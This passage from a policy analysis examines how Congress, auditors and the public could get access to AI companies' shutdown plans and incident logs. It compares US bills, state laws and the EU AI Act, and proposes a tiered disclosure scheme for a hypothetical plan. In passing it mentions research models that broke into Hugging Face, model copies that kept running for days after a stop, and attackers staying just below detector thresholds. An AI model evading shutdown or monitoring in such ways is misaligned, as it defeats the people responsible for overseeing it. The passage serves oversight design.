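In return, the bill would protect companies that file reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and officials could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except under the reporting law itself. Officials could still use it to respond to the danger, and a plaintiff could still prove the facts from other evidence. Moran called the bill an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Companies would probably report more candidly if their reports could not be used against them. But an agency that learned of serious negligence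 from a report would have to prove it with other evidence.

The FRONTIER Act would give Congress the most detail, but mainly when the government intervenes. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' judiciary committees would receive the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment. The material would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary.

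The House Homeland Security Committee, on which DeFazio served in 2007, is not on that list. Congress would learn of incidents that led to no order only through anonymized totals in an annual report, starting in 2028. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the market for licensed reviewers but would have no specific duty to read the companies' plans.

The FRONTIER Act could also limit secret government decisions. It would make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration held back unreleased models in 2026 for that reason, as VandeHei's reporting suggests it may have, the bill would have required a formal order, and four committees would have known within three days.

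None of the three bills lets officials withhold a company's information from Congress, and exemptions from public records laws do not apply to committees. But unlike the 1980 law on nuclear security plans, none of the bills expressly guarantees committees access. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to limit incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know." This limit probably applies to the department's own staff, but a reluctant official could cite it to refuse a committee, as officials did with much the same test in earlier disputes.

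### State laws, Anthropic's draft and the bills' prospects

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and transparency about catastrophic risks. Those are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. The states could argue that obligations already in force are not "new," but the bill would also bar them from enforcing such requirements, so the argument might fail.

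Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road," and the sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single set of rules would be simpler for companies. The bill would also give unredacted plans to a federal official, while California's law gives them to no one. But state legislators could lose the reports they now have some chance of seeing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports, but state legislatures could not.

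Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

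These terms affect disclosure as well as control. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that did poor work or lost its independence could lose its license, but Anthropic's draft has no such check. A judge might see parts of a shutdown plan in a court case, but the company could ask to keep them under seal. It is unclear from the terms The Next Web reported whether a committee could read the plan.

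Public sources show no committee vote on any of the three House bills as of early December 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists H.R. 9477 as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as its only sponsor. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists H.R. 9917 as still in committee. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it "this year," according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Those two bills and the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

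The table shows what each group would receive without a subpoena or a special request:

| Law or bill | Public | Regulator | Outside auditor | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Redacted framework | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | None required | Anonymized annual report; incident reports if officials choose to send them |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Incident reports | None reported in the final version | Incident reports, possibly, if the department chooses to send them |
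| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Summary of the framework, where needed | Unredacted framework and incident reports | Outside evaluators in some cases | No special access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Nothing from the company | Incident reports | None; the department checks compliance itself | A report after a shutdown or other emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Redacted framework and audit reports | Unredacted framework and incident reports | Unredacted records | Emergency orders within three days; anonymized annual report |
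| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Nothing | Incident reports | None | Notice of some reports to ten leaders and chairs |

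## How access to a shutdown plan could be divided

No law yet entitles a legislator to read a company's full shutdown plan, so a committee and a company would have to negotiate access, or Congress would have to set the terms by statute. Either way, the committee could see the parts it needs, such as who can stop a model, without seeing parts it has no use for, such as the password.

### Five ways to share a secret plan

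The simplest arrangement is to publish a summary and keep the full text confidential. Banks' living wills work this way, and so do the redacted safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53. Anyone can hold a company to what it has published. But the company chooses what to leave out, and readers have to trust its choices unless an outsider compares the two versions.

Members of a committee could instead read the full text in a secure room and take no copies, as DeFazio wanted to do in 2007 and as visitors to the EPA's reading rooms do. This would protect the document well, but members would also need an engineer with them to help them understand it.

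A company could also brief only a few congressional leaders, but secrecy rules can keep them from getting the advice they need to judge what they hear. Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, describes an example. Soon after September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency began intercepting some international calls without warrants. Until The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, the Bush administration told only the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight, and it forbade them to discuss the briefings even with their own staff. Leaders who couldn't consult a lawyer were poorly placed to decide whether the program was legal, although its defenders later said that members who thought it illegal could have objected.

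Kitrosser calls any rule that sends secrets to a limited group an "information funnel" and offers two tests for choosing the group. Its members need enough expertise and power to understand the secret and act on it. The group must also be small enough to limit both leaks and officials' fear of leaks, which gives them an excuse to share nothing. A group of eight leaders without staff meets the second test but not the first. For a shutdown plan, a committee's chair, its senior minority member and a few technical staff would do better on both.

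Under a fourth design, an auditor reads everything and tells the committee what is wrong, as GAO did with agencies' continuity plans. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. Auditors would see non-public records, interview staff, and review incident response once or twice a year and again after serious incidents. Boards, executives and some regulators would receive the full report, and outsiders a redacted one. A committee would have to be added to that list. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could be hired as auditors, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

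The last design is full disclosure after a delay. *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser* (2008) suggests a presumption that secrets shared with the intelligence committees become public after five to ten years, unless officials show a reason to wait. Members would also have to acknowledge in writing what they had received. Kitrosser supports these changes by arguing that members get little political credit for demanding secrets and risk blame for endangering the country, so acquiescing is usually safest for them. A member who knows that voters will eventually see the file has more reason to read it carefully.

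Five years is too long to wait before publishing an AI company's shutdown plan, since the company may have replaced the model several times by then. The company could publish each version of the plan a year after replacing it and withhold only the passages still in use.

These designs work better together. Kitrosser favors "successive funneling", in which a small group learns a secret first and may vote to share it more widely. An auditor who found a dangerous fault could tell the committee's two leaders, who could then decide whether to tell the whole committee.

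### Dividing up a hypothetical plan

Suppose a company has a 40-page shutdown plan for a model that its engineers use internally and hospitals use as a paid service. Under the plan, either of two on-call safety managers can stop an internal test. Only the head of security can suspend the paid service, and only the chief executive can overrule a stop. Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The plan also lists the three employees who hold the shutdown keys, the machines that run each copy of the model, the detector settings, and two monitoring gaps the company has not yet closed.

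*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks information by the security risk of sharing it, which offers a way to sort these pages. Organization charts and policies are low risk, procedures are moderate, interviews and incident records are medium to high, and logs, model weights and infrastructure details are the highest. The ranking is meant for a company's own auditors, but the order should be much the same for outsiders.

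In the table below, "committee" means the committee's two leaders and a few cleared staff, who read in a secure room. The committee can read everything the public can, and the auditor can read everything the committee can.

| Part of the plan | Widest audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General triggers | Public | Hospitals need to know what could cut them off |
| Exact detector settings | Auditor | An attacker could stay just below them |
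| Positions that can order or overrule a stop | Public | Readers learn who is accountable, but not whom to threaten |
| Names of the key holders | Auditor | Attackers could bribe or impersonate them |
| Time limits | Public | Outsiders can later compare them with what happened |
| Procedure for finding and stopping every copy | Committee | Members can judge whether staff might miss one |
| Network details and machine locations | Auditor | A saboteur could use them |
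| Passwords and keys | Nobody outside | Nobody needs them to judge the plan |
| Rules for notifying victims and keeping logs | Public | Victims may depend on both |
| Dates of drills | Public | A date reveals no weakness |
| Results of drills | Committee | They may reveal faults that staff are still fixing |
| Conditions for restarting | Committee | Members can check for pressure to restart too soon |
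| Unclosed gaps in monitoring | Auditor | The committee needs only their number and age until they are closed |

The time limits are the most debatable entry. An attacker who knows that staff have 30 minutes could try to finish in 20. But if a limit is safe only while it is secret, it is probably too long, and OpenAI has published its own limits. Someone who knows the general triggers might deliberately set off a shutdown to disrupt the hospitals. That is a good reason to publish "unauthorized access to another organization's systems" as a trigger but withhold the exact signals that set off the alarm.

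An auditor loses little by not holding the keys, since an employee can use one in a drill while the auditor watches. Companies already allow other kinds of restricted access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to two models' internal reasoning for a limited time and capped how much Apollo could request. METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist to review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and could still say where the evidence was strong or limited.

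The policy pages of a shutdown plan are the safest to share but the least informative, because a policy is evidence only of what a company intends. The internal audit paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that attackers breached in 2017. Equifax had procedures in writing for handling incidents, but its staff had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

### Logs after an incident

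A company has time to remove dangerous details from its shutdown plan before anyone asks to see it. Its logs accumulate during the incident and include dangerous details, so access to them needs to be narrower than access to the plan, at least at first. But someone outside the company has to read them soon.

Outsiders first need prompt notice of an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving companies 24 hours to send a government agency a short account of what happened, its effects and their response. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write a "national security case" arguing that the model was safe to release. It would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case, even if nobody was hurt.

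This definition is clearer than asking staff whether an event could "plausibly" have led to disaster. However, Ortega concedes that it gives companies an incentive to make fewer claims, and suggests that the agency might review each case before release to ensure it includes the important claims. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, so it would not have covered the research models that broke into Hugging Face.

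Next, the company has to preserve the evidence. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping records of what the organization did, such as approvals and escalations, as well as what the model did. A committee would probably learn more from the organization's records. They also note that the European Commission's draft report form asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it. In OpenAI's case, the last known copy was shut down ten days after the first stop, so a committee should ask for both dates.

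The auditor would read the raw logs at the hypothetical company's premises. The committee would receive a timed chronology, the reasons for each decision and a count of similar events. The public would receive the same chronology without details of victims or unfixed flaws, and more of the evidence once the victims had repaired their systems. Removing names from the raw logs would not make them safe to publish, because attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymized data.

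*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also favors different levels of detail for the public, for courts and for researchers trying to reproduce an incident. It recommends broad categories over narrative text to protect privacy. Broad categories would work for public statistics, but a committee needs the narrative to learn when staff could have stopped an incident and why they did not.

Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to report. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the EU AI Act, which covers only serious harm, with a proposal by Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to cover all incidents and near misses. *Deviant Machines* (2026) similarly calls for counting both the cases that companies contained and those they did not. The broader rule would mean more work for everyone, but without it a committee could not learn how often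 a shutdown plan succeeds. If companies report only failures, a company that stopped 99 incidents out of 100 will look the same as one that had a single incident and failed to stop it.

### Four questions from a committee

A committee could test these arrangements with four questions that any member might ask.

**Does the plan exist?** The public summary gives a first answer, and the auditor can confirm that a full plan exists. In 2007, the same arrangement would have settled DeFazio's suspicion that there was no plan, without revealing anything in the annexes.

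The public would know when a company had rehearsed its shutdown plan, and the committee would know the results. But a company can pass an easy drill that everyone expects, so the auditor should choose the scenario and page the on-call staff without warning, preferably at night.

**Who can overrule a shutdown?** The public would know that the hypothetical company's chief executive can cancel a shutdown. The committee should also see how often the chief executive has done so and the reasons given, because a power that has never been used is much less worrying than one used before every product launch.

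To find out whether the plan worked, the auditor has to compare its time limits with the logs, because no version of the plan shows what staff did. The auditor must then tell the committee if, for example, staff took five hours instead of 30 minutes. The committee can publish that figure without releasing any of the logs.

The auditor can miss what the company failed to record. A study of cloud services that run generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The auditor should therefore take reports directly from employees and outsiders. Public traces can also help. *Deviant Machines* describes how the research group Transluce used records outside the developer's control to revise the date of the earliest known agent activity from May 2026 to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025.

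### Objections

Companies would probably object first to the risk of leaks. Dividing access limits the damage a leak could do, because nobody on the committee would have a key, a key holder's name or a detector setting. A few auditors would also add little risk if hundreds of employees already know the plan, as the earlier calculation illustrates. Committees could adopt a Senate Intelligence Committee rule, described by the Congressional Research Service, that requires a written record of what classified information is shared outside the committee and who receives it. These measures would not stop a member from reading a page aloud at a hearing, and the company still could not sue.

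Partisan use is harder to prevent. Kitrosser found that by 2008 neither intelligence committee had used its procedure for publishing secrets. In 2018, the House committee's Republican majority voted to release a memo criticizing FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and initially refused to release the Democrats' reply. Giving both parties' leaders the same access, and the right to publish their findings on the same day, would make selective quotation easier to expose, but a chair who dislikes a company could still publicize a failed drill and ignore the successful ones.

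Another danger is that companies will write plans for show, as the oil companies did when they promised to protect walruses in the Gulf of Mexico. Vague promises make this easier. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends replacing phrases such as "may consult experts" with commitments to act when a stated condition occurs. Auditors can check such commitments, and a company would find it difficult to pass a surprise drill with paperwork alone. But a company could still promise only what it knows it can do.

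Companies might also record less if they expect outsiders to read their logs. Congress could require them to keep certain records, and the auditor could check for missing ones. Protecting people who report problems would also help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. These measures can preserve machine records and encourage some people to speak up, but they can't make an engineer write down a doubt rather than just mention it to a colleague.

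The auditor may be the weakest part of the scheme if the company chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the findings, but recognize that an auditor might still go easy on a client to be hired again. They propose a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen American companies' financial auditors since the Enron scandal. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds evidence without a good reason.

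A committee could avoid the problem by choosing the auditor itself or asking GAO to do the work. GAO has no general right to inspect private companies' records, so Congress would have to grant one, and GAO would need more AI specialists. According to the 2025 paper on compliance reviews, private AI evaluators know the technology but have little experience checking compliance, while the large accounting firms have the opposite problem. The paper suggests they work together.

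Independence would still be difficult to guarantee, because many of the people who understand these models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. They also say that nobody can yet perform an audit that would rule out serious deception by the company. Until someone can, a committee would have to treat a clean report as good evidence, but not proof, that a shutdown plan works.
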